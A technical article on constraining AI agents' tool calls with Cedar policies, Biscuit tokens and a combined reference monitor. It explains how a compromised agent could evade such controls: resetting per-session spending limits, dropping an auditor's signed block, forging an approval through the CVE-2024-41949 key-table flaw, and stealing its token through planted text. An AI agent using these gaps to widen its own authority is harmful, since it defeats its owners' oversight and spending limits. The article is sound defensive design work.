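Writing and proving all five took one working day. The framework they rely on took far longer, including about 505 hours on proofs, which run to almost 22,000 lines. Extending it to support three new Cedar features took up to eight days each, so the proofs can be kept current as the language changes.

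Torlak also ran a demonstration tool on eight example applications that Cedar's developers had published. In every application, the median query took less than 20 milliseconds to generate and less than 40 to solve. The most demanding application, with 15 policies, needed 448 queries, which took seven seconds in total. One comparison would add little delay for an agent that already waits several seconds for each reply from a model. The examples are small, so these times may not hold for a company with thousands of policies.

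The tool found possible authoring mistakes in three of the eight applications. Some policies had no effect because another policy already covered the same requests. Redundant policies don't add authority, but an owner who later deletes one of the overlapping permits may wrongly expect the access to end.

The proofs assume that the SMT solver, a large program called cvc5, is correct. They also apply to the version of the analyses written in Lean, while AWS's production service runs a version in Rust. AWS runs both versions on randomly generated inputs every day and compares the results. This kind of testing found nearly two dozen bugs when Cutler and colleagues used it on the rest of Cedar, but it cannot prove that the two versions always agree.

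Another assumption is that every entity mentioned in the policies, the request or the data is present in the data. Torlak explains that without it, almost any interesting property would fail, because a missing entity can cause an error. Suppose an owner permits payments in general, with this exception, and then extends it:

```
old:  forbid payments when { context.amount > 500 }
new:  forbid payments when { resource.on_hold || context.amount > 500 }
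```

With complete data, the new version forbids everything the old one did, and the solver proves that the change only narrows the policy. But if the monitor leaves out the supplier's record, `resource.on_hold` causes an error before Cedar reaches the amount. Cedar then skips the forbid and allows a payment of 700, which the old version would have refused. The proof holds only for complete data, so the monitor has to send it or refuse any request that causes an error.

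### What a proved narrowing leaves open

A proof that a policy change only narrows access doesn't cover changes to the entity data, such as a new entry in the suppliers' register. Cutler and colleagues give the example of a shared to-do list. A policy lets members of a list's readers group see the list. When its owner, Andrew, shares the list with the interns, the application adds the interns' team to that group, and Aaron, an intern, can then read it. Another policy allows Andrew to share the list, and sharing it widens Aaron's access without changing any policy.

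The owner can at least rule out such changes by the agent itself, using the last of Torlak's five analyses to prove that no request is permitted by both the agent's grant and a policy that permits all edits to the suppliers' group. Other people may still edit the group, and Cedar Analysis does not check their edits.

Cedar also keeps no record of earlier requests. The `pay` policy can enforce a total limit of 500 only because the monitor keeps a running total and supplies it as `context.spent`. In August 2026 AWS released Dogwood, a language that extends Cedar with conditions on what an agent has already done, such as "an approval came within the last hour" or "transfers so far add up to less than 5,000". AgentCore policies are now written in Dogwood, and AWS's *Policy authoring guide* says existing Cedar policies remain valid.

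Such rules are easy to get wrong when an agent makes several calls at once. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes three transfers of 2,000 that arrive together under a cap of 5,000. A policy that adds up completed transfers allows all three because none has completed yet, while a policy that adds up requested transfers denies the third.

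In AgentCore the history also covers only one session, and the caller chooses the session's identifier. AWS's *Temporal policies* warns that a new session starts a new count. If the agent's own code sets the identifier, an attacker who controls that code can reset a spending limit at will, so software outside the agent has to set the identifier. A condition can look back at most 24 hours, which is too short for a monthly budget.

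Cedar's analysis tools don't support these conditions on history, and InfoQ reports that this is why AWS made Dogwood a separate language. An owner might still keep part of the guarantee by writing every rule about history as a forbid. Let `P` be the plain Cedar part of the policy. For any given history, the forbids block some set of requests `T`, and the agent may make the requests in `A(P)` that are not in `T`. If the solver proves `A(P') ⊆ A(P)` and the forbids stay the same, removing `T` from both sets leaves the new set inside the old one. This follows only by argument from the decision rule, and it fails if an update also changes the rules about history.

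A proof of narrowing compares a new policy with the old one, not with what the owner wanted, so a policy that passes may still allow too much or too little. If the old policy let the agent pay any supplier, a new one that lets it pay all but one is a proven narrowing. A policy set that denies everything also passes, whatever the old policy was, but it leaves the agent unable to do any work.

Even a short policy can differ from its stated purpose. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives the requirement that refunds be "limited to $500 or less" and then a policy with the condition `context.input.amount < 500`, which refuses a refund of exactly $500. The policy is well typed and contains no contradiction. The solver would find the difference if someone gave it a second policy with `<= 500` to compare, but whoever wrote that policy would already have noticed the mistake. This mistake only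 denies a customer a refund, but the opposite one would give an agent authority that nobody meant to grant, and every later narrowing could preserve it.

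## Biscuit: tokens that any holder can restrict and none can widen

To compare two Cedar policies, someone has to hold both and control which one the monitor uses. That is difficult when the bookkeeping agent passes work to a sub-agent at another company, which then calls a third company's invoice service. The service may have no copy of the owner's policy and no reason to trust either agent's description of it. Biscuit puts the grant in a signed token that is sent with the request. Any holder can add restrictions to the token without contacting the owner, and the service needs only the owner's public key to verify the token.

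The hosting company Clever Cloud developed Biscuit, which became a project of the Eclipse Foundation in 2025. Its main idea comes from macaroons, a kind of token that researchers, mostly at Google, described in a 2014 paper.

### Macaroons and the shared secret

A keyed hash, or HMAC, takes a secret key and a message and returns a short value. Without the key nobody can compute the value, and nobody can work back from the value to the key. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) chains these hashes by using each value as the key for the next message. Suppose the invoice service has a secret `K` and issues macaroon 17:

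```
s0 = HMAC(K,  "macaroon 17")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "path is under /invoices/")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "operation is read")
```

The macaroon contains the three messages and the last value, `s2`, but not `s0` or `s1`. The second and third messages are conditions, called caveats. To add an expiry time, a holder computes `HMAC(s2, "expires at 18:00")` and passes on the longer list with the new value in place of `s2`. The recipient can't remove the expiry, because that would require `s2`, which can't be recovered from the new value. When the service receives the macaroon with a request, it recomputes the chain from `K`, checks that the last value matches, and tests every caveat.

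A service needs the secret `K` to check a macaroon, and anyone who has `K` can also issue a macaroon with no caveats. In practice, only the service that issued a macaroon can check it, so an agent that uses a mail service, a bank and a file store needs three macaroons. If the three services shared one secret instead, each could forge tokens for the other two.

Birgisson and colleagues outline a version with public keys that avoids this, but they warn that it is slower. On their test server, a keyed hash took 2.8 microseconds and an RSA signature took 458. This version also needs a new key pair at each delegation, and generating one for RSA took 54,000 microseconds. Biscuit follows the same pattern but is much faster because it uses Ed25519, a newer signature scheme in which generating a key pair is fast.

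Another drawback of caveats, according to Clever Cloud's *Biscuit, the foundation for your authorization systems* (2021), is that they are just strings of bytes, so each service has to design its own language for conditions and write its own code to test them. Biscuit supplies a common language based on Datalog.

### The signature chain

In a public-key scheme, the holder of a private key signs, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The owner has a root key pair and gives the public half to every service that will receive the token. A token with two blocks looks like this, where `pk` stands for a public key and `sk` for the private key that matches it:

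```
block 0   owner's rights       pk1   signature made with the root private key
block 1   sub-agent's limits   pk2   signature made with sk1
proof     sk2
```

Each signature covers the block's contents and the public key next to it. Biscuit's specification describes how a holder appends a block:

1. The holder generates a new key pair, `pk3` and `sk3`.
2. The holder signs the new block, together with `pk3`, using `sk2` from the proof.
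3. The holder puts `sk3` in the proof and discards `sk2`.

The service that receives the token checks the first signature with the root public key, the second with `pk1`, and so on. It then checks that the private key in the proof matches the last public key.

Suppose the sub-agent wants to remove block 1. The shortened token would end with block 0 and `pk1`, so its proof would have to contain `sk1`, but the sub-agent has only `sk2`. It can't replace block 1 with a more lenient one either, because signing the replacement also takes `sk1`. Reordering the blocks breaks the signatures too. Biscuit's developers publish test tokens with their expected results, and one with reordered blocks fails the signature check before Biscuit evaluates its logic.

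All this depends on the sub-agent never obtaining `sk1`, which is still in the bookkeeping agent's token. If both agents run in one process, or write their tokens to the same log, the sub-agent can use the bookkeeping agent's token.

A holder can also seal a token, which replaces the private key in the proof with a signature made by that key. The signature shows that the last holder had the key, but without the key itself nobody can append another block. A sub-agent can still pass a sealed token to another agent but cannot narrow it first. Sealing therefore suits the final request to a service better than delegation to an agent.

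The first version of Biscuit merged all of a token's signatures into one. GitLab's *Advisories for Cargo/Biscuit-Auth package* records that a cryptography paper described a way to forge these signatures. An attacker could then create a token with any access level, according to Vulners' *HSEC-2023-0002 Improper Verification of Cryptographic Signature*. Restrictions in later blocks do not stop this attack, because the attacker can write block 0. Later versions use the chain of separate signatures described above.

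### The bookkeeping token in Datalog

The contents of a block are facts, rules and checks. Facts and rules work as in ordinary Datalog, except that variables start with `$` and the rule's result stands to the left of an arrow. Rules can also include tests on values, such as comparisons and string prefixes. A check is a condition that must hold for the request to succeed. The owner's block could contain these facts and rules:

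```
// block 0: the owner's grant
right("send_mail", "alice");
right("send_mail", "bob");

right("read_file", $f) <-
  resource($f), $f.starts_with("/invoices/");

right("pay_supplier", $s) <-
  resource($s), approved($s), amount($a), spent($t),
  $a > 0, $t + $a <= 500;
```

The bookkeeping agent appends a block before it passes the token to the sub-agent:

```
// block 1: the sub-agent's limits
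check if operation("read_file"), resource($f),
         $f.starts_with("/invoices/2026/")
      or operation("send_mail"), resource("alice");

check if time($now), $now <= 2026-06-01T18:00:00Z;
```

The first check has two alternatives, and one of them must match. Neither matches a payment, so the sub-agent can't pay anyone.

The verifier is the reference monitor at the service that receives the token. It adds facts about the call, and only the verifier can write allow and deny policies:

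```
// added by the verifier
operation("read_file");
resource("/invoices/2026/may.pdf");
time(2026-06-01T09:00:00Z);

allow if operation($op), resource($r), right($op, $r);
```

The verifier derives all the facts it can, then evaluates every check in the token and any of its own. It tries its policies in order and stops at the first that matches. The call goes ahead if every check passes and the matching policy is an allow. If no policy matches, the verifier refuses the call. Unlike in Cedar, the order of policies matters, so a deny placed after a matching allow has no effect.

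Here are two calls by the sub-agent at nine in the morning:

| Step | Read `/invoices/2026/may.pdf` | Mail bob |
|---|---|---|
| First check in block 1 | passes (first alternative) | fails (neither alternative matches) |
| Expiry check in block 1 | passes | passes |
| Verifier's policy | allow (derived from the rule for files) | allow (block 0 has the right to mail bob) |
| Decision | Allowed | Refused |

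The mail to bob fails although the verifier's policy matches, because one failed check is enough for a refusal. Appending a check thus intersects the old grant with a new condition. The verifier tests both, so nobody has to prove that the new grant is narrower.

`starts_with` compares text, as Cedar's `like` operator does, so the verifier must resolve file paths before adding the `resource` fact. The verifier must also keep the running total in `spent`.

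### Why an appended block can only narrow

Blocks can contain facts as well as checks. Suppose the sub-agent appends a third block with the fact `right("send_mail", "carol")` and tries to mail carol. The verifier's policy would match if it could use that fact.

The specification prevents this by recording an origin for each fact. A fact written in block 2 has the origin {2}. A fact that a rule derives has an origin that contains the rule's own block and the origins of all the facts the rule used. Each rule, check and policy can use only facts whose whole origin lies within the sources it trusts. By default these are as follows:

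| Where the rule, check or policy is | Facts it can use |
|---|---|
| Block 0 | block 0, verifier |
| A later block | block 0, verifier, that same block |
| The verifier | block 0, verifier |

The false right to mail carol has the origin {2}, so the verifier's policy ignores it.

One of the published test tokens contains a less direct attack. Block 0 contains `check if operation("read")`. Block 1 adds the rule `operation("read") <- operation($any)`, which turns any operation into a read. The request is a write, so the rule produces the fact `operation("read")`, but the check in block 0 still fails because it can't use a fact whose origin includes block 1.

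The general result follows from the rule about origins. Let `T` be a token whose last block is `n`, and `T'` the same token with block `n+1` appended. Write `A(T)` for the calls that the verifier allows with `T`. Assume that nothing outside the new block trusts it, and that the verifier supplies the same facts about a call whichever token comes with it. Then `A(T') ⊆ A(T)`:

1. Every fact that the new block states, or that its rules derive, has `n+1` in its origin.
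2. Rules outside the new block can't use any of these facts, so they derive exactly what they derived with `T`.
3. Every old check and every policy of the verifier therefore gives the same result with `T'` as with `T`.
4. If the verifier allows a call with `T'`, all the checks passed, including the old ones, and the first matching policy was an allow. By step 3, the verifier would also have allowed the call with `T`.

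By the induction that applies to any chain of narrowings, no number of appended blocks can permit more than block 0 does.

An error during evaluation stops the authorization and the verifier refuses the call, so errors don't undermine the argument. In one test token, a check overflows Biscuit's 64-bit integers, and the result is an error even though a policy would allow everything. This is safer than Cedar, which skips a forbid policy that causes an error. However, version 3.3 of Biscuit's Datalog language has an operator that replaces an error with a value the check's author chooses, so a careless author can still make a check pass despite an error.

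The second assumption has a small gap. The specification has the verifier add a `revocation_id` fact for every block, so each appended block gives the verifier one new fact. A policy that allowed calls because such a fact was present would let a holder gain authority by appending an empty block. These facts are safe as long as they can only cause refusals.

The scoping rules were different in version 1, where a special symbol inside a fact marked it as privileged. Clever Cloud's *Biscuit tutorial* (2021) gives the example `user(#authority, "user_1234")`, where only the first block or the verifier could add `#authority`. One problem with this approach is that a rule in a later block might copy the symbol into a new fact through a variable. The title of the test with the false read operation still refers to this attack. Origins are harder to fake because the verifier assigns them.

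A later rule, which the documentation of Biscuit's Rust library still describes, let a block use facts from all the blocks before it. The proof also works under that rule, since earlier blocks can't use facts from later ones. But a restriction might be weaker than its author meant. Suppose the bookkeeping agent's block states `reviewed("may.pdf")`, and the sub-agent then appends `check if reviewed("may.pdf")` to restrict another agent, expecting the verifier to supply the fact from its own records. The bookkeeping agent's fact satisfies the check under that rule, but not under the current specification unless the check's author adds `trusting previous`.

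### Restrictions that fail to restrict

The proof guarantees that an appended block adds no authority. It doesn't guarantee that the block removes the authority its author wanted to remove.

The most common mistake is probably writing a restriction as a fact. The bookkeeping agent might append a block containing `read_only(true)` because the verifier has the policy `deny if read_only(true), operation("send_mail")`. The verifier can't use facts from that block, so the deny policy never matches and the sub-agent can still send mail. A restriction added after block 0 has to be a check.

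This is part of a wider problem with policies that depend on the absence of a fact. Biscuit's checks have no way to require that a fact be missing, but a verifier can get the same effect by putting a deny before a general allow:

```
deny if resource($s), on_hold($s);
allow if operation($op), resource($r), right($op, $r);
```

The payment goes through if the verifier's database lacks the `on_hold` fact, just as it does in Cedar when the attribute is missing. Newer versions of the library also accept `reject if`, which lets a block's author refuse calls under a given condition, but it has the same weakness. The remedy is again to require positive evidence, for example with `check if resource($s), cleared($s)`.

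Fact names can also clash. Checks in later blocks can use facts from block 0, so if the owner carelessly writes `resource("alice")` there, the sub-agent's check that mail is going to alice passes for every email, including one to bob. *About Biscuit Authorization*, by the data company Space and Time, describes how the company avoids this by having its verifier reject any token that contains its own `resource` facts.

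Calls with several targets can also get past a restriction, because `check if` and `allow if` need only one match. If a mail goes to alice and carol, and the verifier adds a `resource` fact for each, the check and the policy both match alice and the mail goes out to both. The verifier can decide on each recipient separately or use `check all`, which requires every match to satisfy the condition. The test token for this feature permits operations A and B. A request for both succeeds, and a request for A and a third operation fails.

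### Third-party blocks

Sometimes a grant depends on a statement from somebody else, such as the finance department's approval of a payment. The owner can write a check that accepts the statement only from the finance department's key:

```
check if payment_approved("may") trusting ed25519/<finance key>;
```

The holder asks the finance department for a block, and the department signs it with its own key. The holder then appends it to the token like any other block. The department doesn't receive the token, so it can't use the owner's grant itself.

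This feature is a deliberate exception to the narrowing property. The check fails and the token permits nothing until the finance department's block is added. The token then permits payments, so adding the block widens the token's permissions. The specification describes the purpose of such blocks as "to either expand a token or fulfill special checks".

How much a trusted key can add depends on where `trusting` appears. In the example above, the finance department can satisfy one check, but every call must still fall within the owner's rights. If the verifier instead has a policy such as `allow if operation($op), resource($r), right($op, $r) trusting ed25519/<finance key>`, whoever holds that key can write new rights that block 0 does not limit. An agent that can get signatures from this key without a person's involvement can widen its own grant. When the owner works out the most that such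 a system could permit, they must include everything that any trusted key could add.

An annotation with a key also replaces the default sources instead of adding to them. In the test token for public keys, block 0 contains `query(0)`, and the verifier has a policy that denies the request if `query(0)` appears in a block signed by a particular outside key. The deny doesn't match, because block 0 is no longer one of its sources, and a later `allow if true` lets the request through. Adding a key to an existing deny can therefore disable it. To keep block 0 as a source, the developer has to write `trusting authority` along with the key.

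A prohibition in a third-party block is easy to evade, because the holder chooses which blocks to append. If an auditor signs `suspicious("northgate")` and the verifier denies payments to suspicious suppliers, a compromised agent can leave out the auditor's block. An approval doesn't have this weakness, because the agent can't proceed without it.

A signed approval should also work only with the token for which the third party issued it. With macaroons, a service that tricks a client into sending it a proof could reuse that proof elsewhere, so Birgisson and colleagues have the client bind each proof to the main macaroon. In Biscuit's specification, the third party's signature covers the public key in the token's last block. A holder might get around this by appending a block with the same next key to two tokens, so that an approval for one would also work with the other. Since version 6.0.0,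 released in June 2025, Biscuit's Rust library has replaced the public key in the request to the third party with the last block's signature, which differs between the two tokens.

### The forged request in CVE-2024-41949

In July 2024, the project disclosed a flaw that let a holder skip one of the approvals a token required. To save space, a token stores each public key once in a table, and its `trusting` annotations refer to keys by their position there. A third party writes its block without receiving the token, so the holder's request included a copy of the table, which the holder could change.

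The project's own advisory, *Public key confusion in third party block* (Geal, 2024), explains the attack with abstract parties. In terms of the bookkeeping agent, suppose a payment needs approval from the finance department, and the department's block adds a check that requires the director's approval as well. The attacker proceeds as follows:

1. The attacker appends a block that states the director's approval, signed with a key the attacker has just made. So far it is useless, because no check trusts that key.
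2. The attacker prepares a request to the finance department and replaces the new key in the table with the director's key.
3. The finance department writes its approval and a check that trusts the director's key. Its software finds that key at position 1 in the table and stores "key 1".
4. The attacker appends the signed block to the real token, where position 1 holds the attacker's key.

| Position | Table in the forged request | Table in the token |
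|---|---|---|
| 0 | finance department | finance department |
| 1 | director | attacker |

The check now accepts the false approval from step 1, and the director never receives a request. Every signature is valid, but the finance department signed a block whose meaning depended on data the attacker controlled, much as a monitor can approve a path that the file tool interprets differently.

The advisory rates the severity as low because the attack is complex, needs high privileges and affects only tokens whose third-party blocks contain `trusting` annotations. That rating seems fair for ordinary web services, but it may be too low for agents if the skipped approval is a person's review of a payment.

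The fault was in the specification as well as the Rust library, and GCVE's *Public key confusion in third party block in Biscuit* (2024) lists the specification fault separately as CVE-2024-42350. Version 5.0.0 of the Rust library fixed it. Under the corrected specification, a third-party block starts with an empty table and carries its own keys, and the old field in the request must be empty. Haskell's *Public key confusion in third-party blocks* (2025) describes the same flaw in the Haskell library.

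### Theft, expiry and revocation

Biscuit is a bearer token, so a service accepts it from anyone who presents it. An attacker could plant text that gets an agent to email them its token. The program around the model should store the token as it does passwords, outside the model's context.

Narrowing can also limit the damage from theft. Before emailing alice, the program can append a block that restricts the token to mail to alice and makes it expire after 30 seconds. Someone who intercepts this token could mail alice until it expires, but do nothing else. Birgisson and colleagues suggest the same for web cookies, limiting each one to a single network address and a few seconds. A thief could still repeat a payment in that time, so the service has to give each payment a number and refuse to accept the same number twice.

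A stronger defence ties the token to a key that stays with its rightful holder, so that a copy of the token is not enough to use it. Birgisson and colleagues describe a caveat that requires the bearer to sign a message with a particular private key. A Biscuit verifier could verify such a signature and add a fact naming the key, which a check in the token would then test. This works only if the verifier implements the extra step.

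Expiry is an ordinary check on the `time` fact. If the verifier omits that fact, the check fails and the verifier rejects the token, which is the safe outcome. In another published test, the verifier refuses a 2020 request made with a token that expired in 2018.

According to the Rust library's documentation, Biscuit doesn't attempt revocation (cancelling a token before it expires) because that requires a record outside the token. However, each block has an identifier, its signature. According to the library's code on Docs.rs, two tokens with identical contents still have different identifiers. A verifier can keep a list of revoked identifiers and refuse any token that contains one.

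This makes it possible to revoke part of a chain. Revoking block 0's identifier cancels the bookkeeping agent's token and every token derived from it. Revoking block 1's identifier cancels the sub-agent's token and all its descendants, but leaves the bookkeeping agent working. The sub-agent can't get around this by signing block 1 again, because it doesn't have `sk1`. However, the owner may not know that block 1 exists, since the bookkeeping agent can create it without contacting anybody, so the bookkeeping agent's software has to record each identifier when it delegates. Each service also needs an up-to-date list of revoked identifiers, because a service that checks tokens offline against yesterday's list will accept a token that the owner revoked this morning.

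### Size, speed and evaluation limits

An example token in the library's documentation carries four file rights and takes up 249 bytes. Appending one check increases it to 385 bytes, and 96 of the 136 added bytes are the signature and the next public key. If each sub-agent appended a check of that size, the token could pass through about twenty of them before its text form exceeded the four kilobytes that browsers usually allow for a cookie. Longer checks would reduce that number.

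Birgisson and colleagues timed their macaroon prototype at 96 microseconds per verification in Python and 359 in the Chrome browser. These figures don't apply to Biscuit, which checks one public-key signature for each block and then runs Datalog. Clever Cloud calls the evaluation fast. Checking an Ed25519 signature takes a small fraction of a millisecond on an ordinary computer, so for short tokens with simple rules the delay should be negligible compared with a model's response time.

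Any holder can append rules to a token, and some rules may take a very long time to evaluate, although evaluation always ends, as in ordinary Datalog. For example, with 100 facts of the form `item(...)`, there are ten billion combinations to try for a rule that combines five of them. A compromised sub-agent could send such a token to keep a service busy. The evaluator in Biscuit's Haskell library therefore stops with an error if there are too many facts or too many rounds of derivation, and the call fails. These limits preserve the narrowing property, because an appended block that exceeds them can only cause a refusal. However, a limit on running time can make a slow server refuse a token that a fast one accepts.

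Verifiers can also differ because each programming language has its own Biscuit library. In March 2026, polygloton's *Progress on Datalog v3.3 Support* was still adding the 2025 features to the Go library. The specification requires a library to refuse any token with a block in a newer format than it supports, so the call is usually refused. Functions that each service defines for itself are riskier. A reviewer of saoirse-a's *Expand specification of operators*, a proposed clarification of the specification, asked for a clear warning that such functions must behave identically everywhere. If `is_internal("bob")` returns different results in the bookkeeping agent's software and the invoice service, the agent may append a check that it believes excludes bob, and the service will still let the sub-agent mail him.

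## Checking one request against a Cedar policy and a Biscuit token

The owner can change a Cedar policy at any time, but doing so requires access to the policy store. The bookkeeping agent lacks that access, so it can't use Cedar to restrict a sub-agent it has just started. It can instead append the restriction to a Biscuit token offline, but the owner can't edit a token that is already in use. A monitor that checks every call against both the policy and the token lets the owner keep a central policy, which a solver can analyse, and lets each agent restrict the next.

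*Delegated Authority Evaluations v1.0 Preview* (Zagidulin and Caballero, 2026), a working-group report from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, recommends a similar division. It describes Cedar as "the rulebook for the chain, not the chain". Cedar has no signed grant that one agent can hand to another, and its decisions draw on every permission the principal holds. An agent acting for somebody else can therefore misuse its own wider permissions, as Hardy's compiler did. Checking the token sent with the request limits the agent to the authority in that token.

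### One email through both checks

Suppose the sub-agent holds the token that the bookkeeping agent restricted, and asks to mail the May invoice to alice. The owner has added one more fact to block 0, `agent("bookkeeper")`. A monitor could handle the call like this:

1. It parses the call once and builds both descriptions below from the result.
2. It verifies the token's signatures with the owner's public key and looks for revoked blocks.
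3. It gives Biscuit the facts about the call, then runs the token's checks and its own allow policy.
4. It reads the agent's name from block 0 and uses it as the Cedar principal. It ignores names in later blocks, because a sub-agent could have written them.
5. It runs Cedar, and refuses the call if any policy causes an error.
6. It releases the call only if Biscuit and Cedar both allow it.

```
call      send_mail(to="alice", attachment="/invoices/2026/may.pdf")

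Biscuit   operation("send_mail");
          resource("alice");
          time(2026-06-01T09:00:00Z);

Cedar     principal   Agent::"bookkeeper"
          action      Action::"send_mail"
          resource    Person::"alice"
```

In Cedar, the sub-agent acts under the bookkeeping agent's name, because otherwise somebody would have to write a policy for every new sub-agent. The monitor should also log the identifiers of the token's blocks, or the log will show only that the bookkeeping agent mailed alice.

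| Call by the sub-agent | Token | Cedar policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail alice | allows | allows | Sent |
| Mail bob | refuses (block 1 permits only alice) | allows | Refused |
| Mail carol | refuses | denies | Refused |
| Mail alice, after the owner removes alice from the Cedar policy | allows | denies | Refused |

By removing alice from the policy, the owner stops every existing token from mailing alice, including tokens the owner doesn't know about.

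A Cedar request has only one resource, so if an email has several recipients, the monitor should run both checks for each recipient and send the email only if every check passes.

### Why the combination can only narrow

Let `P` be the Cedar policy and `T` the token, and write `A(T)` for the calls that Biscuit allows with that token. The monitor releases only calls that are in both permitted sets:

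```
released = A(P) ∩ A(T)
```

If a new policy `P'` has `A(P') ⊆ A(P)`, every call in `A(P') ∩ A(T)` is also in `A(P) ∩ A(T)`. The same holds for a narrower token, so narrowing the policy or the token can't add a call to the released set. A released call must be in both `A(P)` and `A(T)`, so neither the Cedar policy nor the token can restore a call that the other removed. This holds only if the monitor runs both checks on every call and describes the same call to each.

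Authority can grow again if the owner issues a new root token or widens the Cedar policy. The owner has to do both to let the sub-agent mail carol, because neither the current root token nor the policy permits it. A thief with the owner's token-signing key therefore still couldn't mail carol, and neither could an intruder who can edit only the Cedar policy. Only block 1 prevents the sub-agent from mailing bob, so the bookkeeping agent can permit it by giving the sub-agent a token without that block. This widens the sub-agent's authority, but not beyond the bookkeeping agent's own. A block from a trusted third party can also widen what a token permits, though only within the Cedar policy.

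A designer might keep the list of rights only in Cedar and write the monitor's Biscuit policy as `allow if true`. The token would then carry only the agent's name and restrictions, and the owner would have one list to maintain. But adding carol to the Cedar policy would immediately let the bookkeeping agent mail carol with its old token, because no check in that token forbids it. Anyone who stole the signing key could also make a token in any agent's name and use all of that agent's Cedar permissions.

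Narrowing the policy may not take effect immediately. Zagidulin and Caballero note that Cedar engines running on other machines keep a copy of the policy and apply changes only when they refresh it. OpenFirma is a system for controlling agents, and the example settings in its *Policies* documentation make the software deny every request once its copy is more than 60 seconds old. Until then, it may still use the older, wider policy. Issuing a narrower token doesn't cancel the old one, which remains valid until it expires or the owner revokes it.

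### What nobody can prove in advance

The combined check is safe even if nobody compares the token with the policy, but comparing them would still be useful. If a token permits mail only to carol and the policy permits mail only to alice and bob, the sub-agent can't send mail to anyone. Without a comparison, it finds this out only when its first call fails. An owner might also want proof that a new root token permits no more than the last one.

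An SMT solver can settle such questions for two Cedar policies. For Biscuit tokens in general no program can, because their rules may be recursive, meaning that a rule can use facts it has itself derived. Containment of recursive Datalog programs is undecidable: no program can determine, for every pair of rule sets, whether one always derives everything the other does. The reason is that recursive rules can imitate a grammar:

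```
s($x, $y) <- a($x, $z), b($z, $y)
s($x, $y) <- a($x, $z), s($z, $w), b($w, $y)
```

These rules connect `x` to `y` if some path between them has a number of `a` steps followed by the same number of `b` steps, such as ab, aabb or aaabbb. Rules like these can express any context-free grammar, the kind that defines the syntax of most programming languages. A program that could compare any two sets of rules could therefore compare any two such grammars, and mathematicians proved in the 1960s that no program can do that. This doesn't affect checking a single call, because the facts are then fixed and the evaluation always ends.

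One way to avoid the problem is to ban recursion. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) describes a protocol that carries Biscuit tokens between agents and offers three levels of Datalog. In the simplest, users only fill in the values of four fixed checks: permitted tools, budget, delegation depth and expiry. The second level allows combined conditions but no recursion. The third is the full language, and a verifier that doesn't support it must reject tokens that use it instead of skipping the parts it can't handle.

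Without recursion, software can replace each derived fact with the conditions behind it until only facts about the call remain. The sub-agent's first check already has that form:

```
(operation = read_file  and  path starts with "/invoices/2026/")
or (operation = send_mail  and  recipient = alice)
```

A solver could compare this formula with a Cedar policy, although AIP doesn't include such a comparison. The two would also need common terms, because the token tests the text of a path while the Cedar policy tests whether the file is in a folder. Without a rule relating these tests, the solver will report an imaginary file whose path starts with `/invoices/2026/` but which isn't in the invoices folder. The monitor could instead supply a fact for every folder that contains the file, and the token could test those facts. This would also remove the need for a recursive rule about nested folders.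 Torlak explains that Cedar's symbolic compiler similarly represents each entity's ancestors as one complete set.

Another option is to write the token's conditions in Cedar. Zagidulin and Caballero suggest this because a solver could then prove, at each delegation, that the new conditions don't relax the old ones. But every service would need a Cedar engine and a compatible schema, and Zagidulin and Caballero found no standard way for organisations to agree on what each other's policies mean. A service that can't evaluate a condition would have to reject the token.

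It is safer to evaluate each agent's policies as a separate set, and require every set to allow the call, than to evaluate them all together. If each restriction is a permit in its own set, an error in it also leads to a refusal. Zagidulin and Caballero propose evaluating the original grant together with later restrictions, written as "additional forbids or narrower permits". Added forbids do narrow the grant, as long as they don't cause errors, but added permits can't narrow it. If the grant permits mail to alice or bob, adding a permit for mail to alice leaves bob permitted, because Cedar needs only one matching permit. OpenFirma's claim that "nothing about adding a rule can accidentally grant new permissions" is wrong for the same reason.

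The owner can also accept any token and rely on the runtime check alone. This needs no translation and permits the full Datalog language, but conflicts between token and policy appear only when calls fail. Running a few expected calls through both checks before the sub-agent starts would catch the obvious conflicts. *InterSAGE* (2026) avoids Datalog and narrows authority by intersecting signed sets of capabilities, which is easy to verify but probably less flexible.

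Banning recursion seems a minor restriction, since none of the bookkeeping rules needs it. The runtime check is necessary with or without the ban, because the owner may change the policy after comparing it with the token.

### When a restriction has no equivalent

So far, one monitor has had both the owner's policy and the token. A mail service at another company has its own rules, so somebody has to translate the owner's restrictions into its terms. Wei and Xiong's composition theorem for AGAC describes what can go wrong.

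A set of clauses `R` contains capabilities, which state what an agent may do, and restrictions, which state under what conditions. `[[R]]` is the set of effects that `R` permits, which are the effects among its capabilities that satisfy every restriction. A translation `τ` rewrites `R` for the next system. The software refuses to translate the clauses if a capability has no equivalent in that system, but it drops any restriction that has no equivalent.

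Suppose a call passes a monitor that enforces `R1`, then another that should enforce `R2` but receives the translation `τ(R2)`. The theorem has three parts:

```
the chain permits only:         [[R1]] ∩ [[τ(R2)]]
in every case:                  [[τ(R2)]] ⊇ [[R2]]
if the meaning survives:        [[τ(R2)]] = [[R2]]
```

The first line is the intersection that any monitors in series enforce. `[[τ(R2)]]` contains `[[R2]]` because a restriction can only remove effects, so dropping one can only put effects back. If `τ` preserves the meaning of `R2`, the chain enforces `[[R1]] ∩ [[R2]]`, as intended.

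Here is what can happen to the rule "summary only, to alice" as it passes through systems with smaller vocabularies:

| System | Details it can express | Its version of the rule | Mail it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's monitor | operation, document, recipient | send mail, summary only, to alice | the summary, to alice |
| Mail gateway | operation, recipient | send mail, to alice | any document, to alice |
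| Mail service | operation | may send mail | any document, to anyone |

A call that passes all three can send only the summary, and only to alice, because the owner's monitor enforces the full rule. If the agent can bypass that monitor and reach the mail service directly, it can send the payroll to a stranger. Each restriction therefore needs at least one monitor that can enforce it in full and that every relevant call must pass. The `mail` policy in the bookkeeping grant, for example, doesn't restrict attachments. If the owner wants the agent to attach only invoices, a check in the token can require that, provided the monitor supplies a fact about the attachment.

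AGAC translates capabilities and restrictions differently, so it is safer for an owner to put details such as the recipient in the capability. If a grant lists "disclose the summary to alice" as one capability, software that follows AGAC's rule refuses to translate it for a service that supports only "send mail". But if the grant lists "send mail" as the capability and adds the summary and alice as restrictions, the software drops both restrictions, and the service accepts any mail.

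Wei and Xiong also suggest sending four fields with each message: a label for the data's sensitivity and origin, a digest (a short fingerprint) of the governing clauses, the grant's version and a sequence number. The receiving monitor could use the digest to detect that something was missing. Neither MCP nor A2A, a protocol for messages between agents, defines these fields.

### Existing systems

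There appear to be no published measurements of Cedar and Biscuit being used together to control an agent's calls. The combined check described here is inferred from the properties of each.

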